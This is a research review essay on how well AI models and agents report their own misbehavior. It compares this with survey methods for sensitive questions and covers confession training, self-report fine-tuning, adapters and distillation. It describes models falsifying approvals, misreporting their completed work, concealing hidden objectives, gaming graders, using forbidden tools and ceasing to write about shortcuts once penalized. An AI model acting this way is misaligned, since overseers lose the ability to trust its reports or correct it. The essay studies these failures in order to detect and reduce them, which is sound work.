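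The main advantage of a report on finished work is that the model can usually consult the transcript. It doesn't need special knowledge of itself, because another reader of the same transcript could write an equally good report. The detector in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* used GPT-6 Astra to compare each report with the log of the preceding work, without seeing anything that happened later. It caught 87% of the faulty claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were faulty. The agents could therefore have avoided many of these errors by checking their own logs, though some may have lacked GPT-6 Astra's ability to interpret them.

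A model that predicts its own behavior usually has no record of its past behavior to consult. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a tendency across many situations may not be represented anywhere in the model while it answers a single question. Giving the model such a record helps, but their comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 showed that another model can use the record at least as well.

The transcript helps less when an agent describes what its work achieved. It may show that the agent changed a file and that a test passed, but not that the program will work under untested conditions. Many false reports are about results the transcript doesn't establish, which may explain why admissions of failure were accurate more often than claims of success in *AgentSWE*. An agent that has seen its program crash can report the failure from direct evidence, but it has to infer that a program will work in cases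 it hasn't tested.

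## Whether serious misbehavior is reported less, and whether asking differently helps

An agent that admits every skipped check but conceals the two times it deleted someone's data will have a low omission rate. Most users would prefer an agent that did the reverse, so it matters whether omissions become more common as violations become more serious.

The evidence mostly suggests that people are less likely to report serious offenses than minor ones. In a study published in 1974, Elliott and Voss found that high school students in southern California admitted 83% of the offenses in their arrest records. According to Thornberry and Krohn, the students left out serious offenses more often than minor ones. The National Youth Survey showed the same pattern, but mainly under the tight matching rule, so much of the gap may reflect how respondents described serious offenses.

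Drug tests avoid this problem, because a urine sample does not depend on what anyone calls the offense. In 1988 an American program interviewed men shortly after their arrest and asked them for a sample. Thornberry and Krohn give these results:

| City and drug | Admitted use | Tested positive | Lowest possible omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, marijuana | 28% | 30% | 7% |
| Philadelphia, marijuana | 28% | 32% | 13% |
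| Houston, marijuana | 15% | 43% | 65% |
| New York, cocaine | 47% | 74% | 36% |
| Philadelphia, cocaine | 41% | 72% | 43% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if the same men gave both interviews and samples. For every 74 men in New York who tested positive for cocaine, at most 47 admitted using it, so at least 27 did not. The true omission rates are higher if some of the men who admitted using a drug tested negative, because then fewer of those who tested positive admitted using it.

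In New York and Philadelphia, the men concealed cocaine use at a clearly higher rate than the minimum implied by the marijuana figures. Houston does not fit this pattern, since at least 65% of the men there who tested positive for marijuana did not admit using it. The circumstances of an interview may matter as much as the seriousness of the drug. All these men were in custody, where some may have feared further trouble and others may have thought drug use trivial compared with the charge against them.

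Seriousness affects answers in at least two ways. People are more likely to remember a robbery than a scuffle, which should reduce omissions, but they also have more to lose by admitting to the robbery. An omission rate shows only the combined effect. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the cocaine figures, because urine tests detect only recent use.

Consistent answers don't show that people report serious offenses accurately. In the National Youth Survey's retest, 96 to 100% of respondents gave answers about serious offenses that differed by no more than two acts, compared with 80 to 95% for minor assaults, minor thefts and property damage. But most people have never committed a serious offense and correctly answer "none" both times. If 3% of respondents have committed a robbery and all of them deny it twice, the answers agree perfectly. The correlation between the two sets of answers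 depends more on the few people who report something, and for the number of felony thefts it was only 0.52, the lowest of the 22 that Huizinga and Elliott calculated.

### Severity in models' self-reports

Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, and the predictions averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates. The largest gap, 42 points, was on PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent under growing pressure will use a forbidden tool. Every model predicted that it would never use the tool, which means the gap equals the measured rate of use. The same predictions would have produced a gap of 10 points if the models had used the tool 10% of the time, so the size of the gap does not show that models understate serious misbehavior more.

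For comparison, the study included control questions about AI agents in general. The table shows how many percentage points the average prediction was above or below the measured rate for the six evaluations in which a high rate means misbehavior.

| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forbidden tool (PropensityBench) | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
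| Blackmail and other harmful acts | −33 | −17 |
| Breaking an airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Giving in to a user's pushback | −8 | +5 |
| Gaming a scoring rule | −2 | +31 |

On PropensityBench, most of the understatement was already present when the question concerned other agents. The difference between the two columns, which better measures how much models favor themselves in their answers, was largest for gaming a scoring rule. The only misbehavior possible in that evaluation was choosing a wrong quiz answer because it earned more points, which is not the most serious behavior on the list. The benchmarks also differ in much more than severity, so ranking them cannot show the effect of severity.

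A smaller experiment in the same study changed how bad a behavior sounded without changing the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar first asked models about the scoring-rule evaluation in general terms, then added detail that described the behavior as picking the wrong answer for points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. Similar detail slightly improved predictions of factual knowledge, where no answer was incriminating. The results suggest that models deny a behavior more when the question makes clear that it is misconduct, although the longer description may also have changed how the models interpreted the question.

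These results concern what models say they would do. A limited search found no study that compares how often models disclose minor and serious violations they have already committed. *Unfinished-Bench* comes closest. Its scenarios range from sending messages without a required sign-off to destroying mailboxes that a company must keep for a lawsuit, but it breaks down the final reports only by model, not by severity. The six models that most often broke rules disclosed the violation in 24 of 119 reports, while the other six did so in 43 of 59. The group that broke rules more often was therefore less open about it, but this does not show how openness depends on the severity of a violation.

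Some of the most serious violations in the benchmark ended in false reports. Muse Glimmer 30B needed a finance chief's signature on a regulatory return. It recorded an approval that the finance chief had never given, submitted the return and presented the approval as fact in its final report. The model gpt-oss-120b notified 6,412 email subscribers by publishing a status update without the required sign-off, then described the update as still a draft. These runs were chosen as examples of serious consequences, so they don't show how common such false reports are.

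### The case for the opposite pattern

Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI expect serious misbehavior to be easier to confess, at least for models trained to do so. They write that "the more egregious and intentional the misbehavior, the easier it should be" for the model to provide convincing evidence of it. Their training rewards a confession only for its honesty, and confessing does not change the reward for the original task. A model that rigged a test can point to the line of code that did it, and the model judging the confession can check that line more easily than it can search the whole program for faults.

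The argument is plausible, but the evidence supports only part of it. Barak and colleagues found that models more often failed to confess when they had broken an instruction through confusion than when they had done so intentionally. A confused model may not know it has anything to confess. However, an intentional violation can be trivial. In one of their examples, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making them the right length, and later admitted that the sentences did not comply.

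A serious violation can also be hard to verify. A commenter on the post pointed out that the typical worrying violation is one a human would hardly notice, such as tampering with a measurement. If the model's self-report lists no violation, checking it may be as hard as checking the original work. The argument about evidence therefore applies to conspicuous violations, which need not be the most serious.

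One of OpenAI's results shows how a model can confess to only the less serious part of what it did. In this evaluation, the model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After training, its confessions seemed to get worse. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting incorrect answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. These responses count as confessions under a loose matching rule, but not under a strict one that requires the model to state its motive.

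### A test that could decide between them

To isolate the effect of severity, a researcher would have to hold constant how easy the violation is to detect and how clear the rule is. If serious violations leave more obvious traces, a model may admit them because a denial would be pointless. If minor violations break vaguer rules, a model may leave them out because it does not regard them as violations.

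Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can do so only by deleting a folder. Its instructions forbid deleting the folder without the owner's approval, and the owner is away. The instructions, the delete command and the log that records its use are the same in every version of the task. Only the description of the folder's contents changes: a colleague's old wallpaper images, the only copy of a colleague's report, or medical records that a court has ordered a hospital to keep. Beforehand, people who have not seen any of the agents' answers rate how serious each deletion would be.

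The researcher then asks the same question after every run, including those in which the agent left the folder alone. A scorer reads the answers with the description of the contents blanked out, so the severity of the act cannot influence the scoring. The researcher would need about 160 violations at each level of severity to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the omission rate from 30% to 45% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

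Agents will probably delete medical records less often than wallpaper, so the few runs with a serious violation may come from models, or lines of reasoning, that are unusually careless in other ways too. To deal with this, the researcher can run a second version of the test, taking saved runs in which an agent deleted the wallpaper, changing only the description of the folder, and asking the question again. This gives closely matched pairs, but the model has to account for an act it might not have committed if it had read the new description. A result that appears in both versions would be much more convincing than one that appears in either alone.

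OpenAI's claim also combines severity with intention, so the test should separate them. It could show half of the agents the rule before they have a chance to delete anything, and the other half only afterwards. If the second group leaves more deletions out of its reports regardless of what the folder contained, knowledge of the rule matters more than severity. If omissions rise with severity even among agents that knew the rule, the part of OpenAI's claim about egregious misbehavior is wrong for those models.

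### Making it safer for people to answer

Survey researchers have long tried to make sensitive questions easier to answer honestly. The simplest method is to have respondents enter their own answers instead of giving them to an interviewer. In a study of American adults that Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith published in 1996, 44.8% reported ever using drugs when an interviewer read the questions and typed the answers. The figure was 58% when respondents typed their own answers and 66.3% when they also heard the questions through headphones.

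Higher figures are not necessarily more accurate, and Thornberry and Krohn note that researchers still needed to check them against outside evidence. Privacy does not always change the answers. The Seattle researchers randomly assigned young people to an interview or a questionnaire, answered either anonymously or under their names, and found no method consistently better than the others.

Randomized response gives a respondent more protection than a private room. The respondent tosses a coin where nobody else can see it. On heads the answer must be "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails the respondent answers truthfully. A "yes" therefore does not reveal whether that person has done anything. If *q* is the probability of a forced "yes", π is the share of people with the behavior, and λ is the share who answer "yes", then

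λ = *q* + (1 − *q*)π, so π = (λ − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

In Thornberry and Krohn's example, 70 of 100 people answer "yes" to a question about marijuana. With a fair coin, *q* is 0.5, so the estimated share of users is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 40%.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, its standard error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for truthful answers to a direct question. The estimate is also wrong if people don't follow the instructions. If 10 of the 50 people who toss heads say "no" because they don't want to look guilty, the number of "yes" answers falls to 60 and the estimate falls from 40% to 20%. Gingerich (2014), in *When to Protect?*, reports that people seem to disregard the instructions most often in this forced-answer version.

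Other versions have no answer that is obviously safe. In the crosswise model, a respondent considers two statements at once, such as "my mother was born in October, November or December" and "I would pay a bribe to avoid a traffic ticket". The respondent says only whether exactly one of them is true, or else both or neither. The researcher knows how common such birthdays are but not when any particular mother was born. If *p* is the probability that the birthday statement is true and λ is the share who answer "both or neither", then

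λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π), so π = (λ + *p* − 1)/(2*p* − 1).

The formula requires *p* to differ from one half, since otherwise the answers would carry no information about bribes.

Respondents who misunderstand this question can inflate the estimate, because a random choice between the two answers enters the formula as a 50% chance of the behavior. Suppose only 1% of people would pay a bribe, and 10% of respondents answer at random. The estimate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. A researcher who expected people to conceal bribery might take the inflated estimate as proof that the method had uncovered it.

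### List experiments and checks on known offenders

A list experiment hides individual answers without using a coin or a birthday. Half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the average counts are 1.5 and 1.8, the difference suggests that the sensitive statement is true of 30% of people. If every statement on the longer list is true of someone, their count reveals their answer to the sensitive one. Respondents can also deny everything by answering "none".

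List experiments are imprecise too. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions on the same topics and found that the direct questions were typically off by less than 10 percentage points, and in some areas by about zero. With 1,000 respondents and counts whose standard deviation is 1, a list experiment has a standard error of about 6 points. It would usually be more accurate than a direct question with a bias of 10 points, but less accurate than one with a bias of 3.

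Blair and colleagues' estimates of these biases assume that the list experiments were unbiased. Comparing people's answers with their arrest records does not require this assumption. Tracy and Fox (1981) sent interviewers to the homes of people in Philadelphia who had arrest records, without telling the interviewers about the records. Some respondents answered ordinary questions about how often the police had arrested them, while others used randomized response. According to Thornberry and Krohn, randomized response reduced the error by about 10% overall. It reduced the error by about 74% for people with more than one arrest but increased it for people with only one.

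The result for repeat offenders suggests that some of them had been concealing arrests, since a randomizing device cannot help people remember arrests they have forgotten. For people with a single arrest, the noise from the device may have outweighed the benefit of privacy. But this was a reverse record check, so it could not show whether the method would make innocent people seem guilty. In an earlier test in Seattle, Weis and Van Alstyne found that randomized response drew no more admissions than ordinary questions.

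Reviewers disagree about how well these methods work. Gingerich cites several reviews and validation studies in favor of randomized response. Jann, Krumpal and Wolter (2019), in *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys*, describe the findings on randomized response and list experiments as "mixed and often inconclusive".

Even when these methods work, they estimate how common a behavior is in a group. In the marijuana example, 40 of the 70 people who answered "yes" have used the drug, so a "yes" raises the probability that a person has used it from 40% to only 57%. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent broke a rule in a particular run would learn little from such an answer.

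### Asking models about other agents, or about two situations

The indirect methods that work best on models use an easier question and don't promise privacy. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about AI agents in general rather than about themselves, the average understatement fell from 19 percentage points to 7. In a follow-up with six smaller models, 72% of predictions were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. Models tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked what they would do, but were more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical agent.

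The general question reduced understatement but did not make the estimates more accurate. The average error, ignoring direction, was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the question about the model itself. The general question replaced some underestimates with overestimates, as it did for gaming a scoring rule. It is useful for avoiding false reassurance, but anyone who needs a particular model's rate still has to measure it.

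The researchers also showed models two situations and asked in which one they would be more likely to misbehave, so the models didn't have to state an incriminating rate. The models' answers correlated with their behavior at +0.22 on average, compared with +0.04 for direct questions. On PropensityBench, where models answered direct questions only with denials, the correlation for comparisons was +0.21. This method can show which situation is more likely to lead to misbehavior, but not whether the model would misbehave in 1% or 90% of such cases.

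Forced choices also reduce flattering answers to personality questionnaires. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer as invented characters with specified personalities. On ordinary rating scales, the models made the characters look better than specified. Having the models choose between statements of similar desirability greatly reduced this effect, and the answers still largely matched the specified personalities. However, the researchers compared the answers with written character descriptions, so the study does not show that forced choices reveal what a model has done.

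### Why privacy may not help a model

Methods that rely on privacy did worse. Blandfort and Pawar ran a list experiment with six models and four evaluations, including PropensityBench. Each model said how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, and the researchers compared the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior (95% confidence interval −0.09 to +0.10), although the experiment used roughly half of the calls the study made to obtain predictions. Promising the models anonymity did not change their denials.

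Randomized response helped with only one model, on questions about giving in to pushback, and the useful information came from how often the model chose the deniable answer rather than from honest answers. Another model stopped denying misbehavior on PropensityBench when the question was asked in slang and said that models do this all the time. Its answers then had a correlation of +0.47 with its recorded behavior. The same wording produced denials or noise in other models. Researchers who try many wordings on many models can expect an occasional success that does not generalize.

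*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports more positive results for list experiments about attitudes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 each read a list of two true and two false scientific statements and said how many they agreed with. In half of the runs, the list also contained a statement such as "Torture can sometimes be justified." The counts implied that Claude and Gemini agreed to some extent with statements defending torture, mass surveillance, discrimination and a first nuclear strike. When asked directly for a yes or no, Claude rejected all four and Gemini accepted only the one on surveillance. With both methods, GPT-5 accepted only the surveillance statement.

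Adding the false statement "The Sun rises in the West" did not change the counts, so a longer list alone does not explain the result. A better control would have been a harmless statement that is true in some cases and false in others, because a model may be unsure whether to count any claim that something "can sometimes be justified", whatever its subject. Chupilkin also found that models expressed some agreement with more of the statements when they could answer on a scale from 0 to 100, so some of the apparent concealment may come from forcing a qualified opinion into a yes or no. An opinion about torture also cannot be checked against a behavioral record, so these results do not contradict the null result for predictions of conduct.

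Blair and colleagues' theory of sensitive questions helps explain why privacy may have so little effect on models' answers. They argue that sensitivity distorts an answer only if four conditions hold. The respondent must have some audience in mind, believe that this audience can learn or guess the answer, believe that it prefers a particular answer, and expect to be worse off for not giving that answer. Randomized response and list experiments target the second condition by making the answer harder to infer.

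A model has little reason to believe that anyone has removed this condition. It cannot toss a coin in private, because if the researcher puts the result in the prompt, the researcher knows it, and if the model chooses the result in its written reasoning, the developer may be able to read it. A promise of anonymity is also only text in the prompt, and the model usually cannot check who will see its answer.

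The theory may also not apply. Training may have made "I would not" a model's standard response to any question about misconduct, regardless of who is listening. Privacy would then make no difference, but asking about other agents could still change the answer. A model may also lack accurate information about how often it misbehaves, in which case it has nothing to conceal. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. I think ignorance explains much of the null result, because models predicted their behavior only moderately well even when shown the exact test items.

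A model that has just finished a task is in a different position because it can read what it did in the transcript. None of these studies tested indirect questions on a model in that position. The closest evidence comes from Casademunt and colleagues, whose censored models judged their own answers more accurately when the researchers attributed those answers to another model, although the researchers also changed the wording of the question.

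A researcher could easily test these methods on finished work by taking saved runs with and without a violation, making several copies of each, and adding a different form of the question to each copy. One form could ask what the model did, another what "the agent in this transcript" did, and a third which of two runs departed further from its instructions. Each copy of the model sees only one question, so its answer can't be influenced by earlier ones, as a person's could be. For the forms that ask about a single run, the researcher can then compare both omission rates and false-confession rates. If a question raises admissions equally in runs with and without a violation, it has only made the model more inclined to say yes.

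## How training changes what models admit

Besides rewording questions, developers can train a model to report its own misbehavior, and several research groups have done this with some success. Training for other purposes also affects what a model admits, sometimes a great deal and without anyone intending it.

### A separate reward for confessing

Developers train most current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. A grader can mistake an answer that looks right for one that is right, so the model may learn to cheat. Barak and colleagues keep this reward unchanged and add a second one. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it to write a confession report with a fixed structure. The report lists the instructions a good answer should have followed, including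 unstated ones, whether the answer followed each of them, and any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model then scores the report only for honesty.

The model could also learn to fool the judge that scores its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept this, but argue that honesty is the easier way to score well. In their example, a model facing a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training favors tricking the grader. For the confession, suppose the judge accepts a false denial with probability *d* and a true confession with probability *v*. An honest confession then earns more reward on average whenever *v* > *d*, however hard the original problem was. That condition should hold for conspicuous cheating, but not always for violations that a human would hardly notice.

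Barak and colleagues tested the argument on the tasks with prescribed sentence lengths. They deliberately chose a weak judge that was bad at counting, and used it to score both the answers and the confessions. At first the judge caught about half of the answers that broke the rule, but the model's false word-count labels fooled it more often as training went on. Over the same period, the share of rule-breaking answers that the model admitted to rose to nearly 100%. The confessions remained accurate for answers that followed the rule, so the model was not simply confessing every time.

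On tests unlike the training tasks, training mainly made confessions more definite. A model that had misbehaved became less likely to say it was unsure whether it had done so, and more likely to list the act as a failure to follow an instruction. The measured improvement would have been smaller if "unsure" had counted as an admission. In runs without misbehavior, training made little difference because the untrained model already correctly denied the misbehavior or didn't mention it.

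The confession judge does not need a record of what really happened, so OpenAI can add confessions to its ordinary training tasks instead of building special traps with known answers. For the same reason, a high confession reward is not evidence of criterion validity. Barak and colleagues warn that a confession's fixed structure may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. A model's free-form reasoning can reveal those problems, and in many of their tests a monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that read the confession. Most of those tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confessions are not designed to report. Confessions, however, still work when a model writes no reasoning.

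### More honest or more thorough

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, accepts that the confessions improved but doubts that the model became more honest. In a public exchange with Barak and Gabriel Wu, who both worked on the method, Marks pointed out that the tests gave the model no clear reason to lie about its misbehavior. Barak agreed that OpenAI had not designed the tests to give it one, and that GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well even without the training. OpenAI's researchers had examined the trained model's failed confessions and attributed all of them to confusion or ambiguity. They then examined the untrained model's failures and found no deliberate omissions either. If the untrained model was not lying in these tests, a reduction in lying cannot explain the improvement.

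Marks first suspected that the model had only learned what the judge rewarded. Wu replied that training and testing used different questions. The training judge scored the accuracy of the whole report, while the test judge checked for an admission of one particular act. Marks dropped this suggestion and proposed that the trained model was more thorough. Wu thought this might be true but would not rule out an increase in honesty, and argued that for most purposes, trying harder to find the right answer is close to being more honest. Wu also acknowledged that on some tests the trained model admitted slightly more often to acts it had not committed.

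The word-count experiment is consistent with both views because OpenAI did not train a comparison model that could learn the same trick without being rewarded for confessions. Wu expected such a model to confess much less accurately. Marks expected its confessions to stay as good or improve, partly because of unpublished experiments in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. Barak said OpenAI would consider running the comparison but described it as technically cumbersome.

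For a user who only wants a low omission rate, a confession is equally useful whether the model checked its work more carefully or stopped hiding something. But more careful checking helps only when a model has overlooked or misjudged a failure, so it gives no reason to expect better confessions from a model that knows what it did and withholds it. To find out whether training helps in that case, researchers have to start with a model that lies.

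### Learning to admit wrong answers

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) first gave GPT-4.1 ordinary assignments with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective confidential. For example, as a tutor it had to get the user to open a suspicious link, and as a travel planner it had to keep sharing the user's location with an outside email address. When they later asked GPT-4.1 whether it had goals beyond helping the user, it always denied it.

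Li and colleagues' method, self-report fine-tuning, uses much simpler material. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case on example conversations. The researchers made two conversations from each of 385 school-level questions, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

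Li and colleagues then tested the trained model on four assignments, running each one 20 times with a hidden objective and 20 times without. They report the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of admissions that are true and *R* is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. The average score rose from 0 to 0.98. Since the false-confession rate was at most 1%, this implies that the model failed to admit roughly 3 to 4% of its hidden objectives.

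Under further questioning, the trained model revealed 28 to 100% of the details of its hidden objective, depending on the assignment, compared with none for the untrained model. Li and colleagues also gave the model an innocent second objective to mention as a decoy, but this protected the real one in only one of the four assignments. Opening with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials and refusals than opening with a multiple-choice question. The model was also less willing to say that its behavior could cause harm, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, were not obviously harmful.

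This study checked confessions against the model's instructions, scoring a confession as true if the researchers had given the model a hidden objective. The model achieved that objective in 45 to 100% of runs, depending on the assignment. A score of 0.98 therefore shows that the model discloses the objective it was given, which is easier to report than its actions over a task of up to 150 turns.

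Training on the wrong answers was essential. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the honest replies, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation, detection fell sharply on two of the four assignments and the model revealed no details on any of them. GPT-4.1 probably had little to learn from the replies alone, because it already judged its answers correctly 99% of the time. Training it only to give wrong answers reduced this to 72%. The full method seems to create a form of dishonesty and correct it at the same time, and the correction carries over to hidden objectives. Marks concludes more generally that honesty training works when it covers situations where the model would otherwise be dishonest.

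Another experiment used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gives a wrong answer, usually the same one. Training on factually correct replies, which taught the model to reject answers it believed, removed most of the effect. Training on replies that matched the model's beliefs, and were therefore factually wrong, restored much of it. This suggests that the method teaches models to report what they believe, which is how Xiao and colleagues define honesty. The method would not correct a model's mistaken beliefs about its own work.

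### The cost of training on wrong answers

Chaurasia, Tan and Li examined the side effects in a 2026 follow-up. They asked several trained versions of GPT-4.1 factual questions that GPT-4.1 itself had answered correctly. The model from the original study got 43% wrong, and a new version trained in a similar way got 48% wrong, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1. The researchers therefore consider the method suitable for auditing but not for a model that people will use.

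Training the model to admit mistakes it really makes, instead of wrong answers it would never give, reduced the error rate to 11% but also removed most of the benefit. In one test, the researchers inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, then told the model to defend the answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on invented errors confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as without training. The reason is unknown. Training on mistakes the model firmly believed worked about as well as training on mistakes it rarely made, which counts against the explanation that the model believed its own mistakes and so did not learn to admit to saying anything it thought was false.

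Li and colleagues found another side effect: when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the trained model followed the developer in 61% of cases, down from 72%. This complicates their main result because the hidden objectives came with an instruction to keep them secret, and a model that disobeys such instructions more often will also confess more often. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, but they recommend tests in which a model can confess without disobeying.

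A developer can avoid both side effects by having the original model do the work and questioning the trained model about the transcript. Li and colleagues found that this still worked much better than questioning GPT-4.1, though it revealed fewer details and decoy objectives became more of a problem. However, one model is then answering questions about another model's work, so its answers are only loosely self-reports.

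### Separating the confession from ordinary answers

Marks's group at Anthropic trained models on self-reports of deceptive behavior and raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% on five tests that differed from the training. Three of the tests used models that had separately been trained to lie. The researchers also tried to get the model to always tell the truth inside a marked block of text, even if it lied in its ordinary replies. They trained it to write honestly inside the block and, in one version, to lie about the same questions outside it. None of these attempts worked better than making the model more honest in general, and the model still lied inside the block about facts it had learned to conceal. OpenAI's confession report relies on a similar separation. Barak thinks OpenAI's results are more encouraging but agrees that the idea needs more work.

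In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train an honest reviewer into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model works, so it cannot affect the model's answers. The researchers then switch it on, and the model reviews the answer it has just given and marks it pass or fail.

They tested this on a model organism whose developers had trained it to exploit a grader's fictional preferences, such as a liking for country populations in parentheses, and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to exploiting a preference. With the adapter, it admitted this in 96.6% of the answers where it had done so and falsely confessed in 4.7% of the others. An ordinary version of the same Llama model, which had no information about the fictional preferences, flagged 46.1% of the exploiting answers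 and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the others.

Some of the gap between 46% and 97% may come from practice, because the ordinary model had not been through the reviewer training. The written reviews are better evidence than the gap that the adapter draws on what the model knows. They often name the specific preference that an answer exploited, and many mention the fictional Oxford study that described it, which no outside reader could have inferred from the answer. The pass or fail marks were less reliable than the reviews, because the model often described the trick accurately but argued that it was legitimate and passed the answer. The adapter was also poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent such figures as false when it writes them.

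Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, leave the suspect model unchanged and question a second model, the student, which they train to imitate the suspect's answers to ordinary chat requests, a process called distillation. The student may learn the suspect's hidden behavior faster than it learns to conceal it. The suspects were 14 model organisms, each trained to have a secret tendency, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it. Other researchers had built these organisms from a Llama model, and the same Llama model served as the student.

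| Encouragement to disclose in the prompt | Suspects' confession rate | Students' confession rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a generic description | 4% | 16% |
| A request for honesty | 7% | 40% |
| A direct question about hidden behavior | 22% | 65% |

The students' figures are the highest that each reached during training, which favors the students somewhat, although Prasanna and colleagues found that other ways of choosing the figures gave similar results. For some tendencies, the confession rate rose and then fell, possibly because the student learned the tendency before it learned to conceal it. To check whether distillation itself produces confessions, the researchers repeated it with an innocent model as the suspect. Under the direct question, the resulting student confessed to 12 of the 14 tendencies in at most 1.5% of answers, but the rate for the other two reached 16.5%.

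The method has limits. A smaller Llama student confessed in only 18% of answers, less often than the suspects themselves. Students also learned little from organisms trained with a different method to deny their behavior, and confession rates rose only from 0.3% to 7%. A student's confession is also only indirect evidence about the suspect, and it describes a tendency rather than a particular act. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* addresses individual acts more directly by training agents to call a reporting tool whenever they misbehave covertly.

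### Training that leaves disclosure to chance

A model that admits its failures may stop doing so when developers train it to be better at something else. Feng and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to report its failures, then trained it further on their arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. They repeated this second stage 20 times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the puzzles and the answers the model tried. The resulting models were similarly good at the puzzles but differed widely in how often they admitted failure. The table also shows the results of three variations.

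| What differed between the runs | Runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (Qwen) | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| Random seed (another model, OLMo) | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Rounding in the computer's calculations | 6 | 33–46% | 19–85% |
| Chance in the second half of training | 10 | varied much less | 11–88% |

Feng and colleagues changed only the rounding by keeping the same seed and data but processing each batch of examples in differently sized portions. With exact arithmetic, the result would have been the same. When they repeated a run unchanged, they got an identical result all five times. For the last row, they saved eight models halfway through training and continued from each one ten times. The table gives the widest range among the eight.

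The average hides differences among the 20 Qwen models. They admitted 63% of their failures on average, compared with 68% for the model they started from, but half of them admitted more than that model did. When a model did not admit a failure, it either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. The latter happened in 9 to 28% of all failures, depending on the run.

### Why disclosure drifts, and a partial remedy

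Feng and colleagues attribute the differences to the reward, which does not specify what the model should say when it fails. The model learns from its own answers, so a small chance difference early in training can grow by changing the answers it learns from later. To test whether this happens only with admissions, they taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" in some of its answers, without any rule for when to say it. After further training, the share of answers containing the phrase ranged from 0 to 90% across the resulting models. The researchers then ended each prompt with one of two markers and taught the model to use the phrase after only one of them. At the end of training, 19 of 20 models still followed this rule perfectly.

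The reward can also discourage admissions, because a model admits failure only in failed attempts, and training makes everything in a low-scoring attempt less likely. In a small pilot, shielding the admission from this effect raised the disclosure rate by an average of 19 percentage points. But in larger experiments, it did not reliably reduce the differences between runs.

Formatting also affected admissions. The model had learned to report failures from examples in which a blank line came before the report. When Feng and colleagues inserted that blank line themselves, the model admitted failures more often and more consistently between runs. Adding a message that the answer was incorrect did not make the admissions any more consistent.

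Developers can reward admissions directly, as OpenAI does, if they know which behavior they want and can score it. But a reward cannot strengthen a behavior that has disappeared from the model's answers. Feng and colleagues propose a broader safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point, which they apply only to failed attempts in the correct format. In 20 pairs of runs, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of the disclosure rate from 19 to 9 percentage points. Slower learning accounts for part of the reduction, since models trained without the penalty had a standard deviation of 14 points when they were as good at the puzzles as the penalized models.

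The penalty reduced the share of route-finding problems that small models solved by about 8 percentage points. It increased the share solved by a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, by about 7 points, but Feng and colleagues tested this on only one task. The penalty also preserves the starting model's habits, so a model that conceals its failures before training will tend to keep concealing them.

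These experiments used fairly small models and artificial puzzles, and smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large differences. The results show that disclosure can change while ability stays the same, but not how often this happens in commercial models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

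### An accidental penalty at Google

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the reward did not depend on what the model said about its failures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model was penalized for discussing shortcuts openly. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

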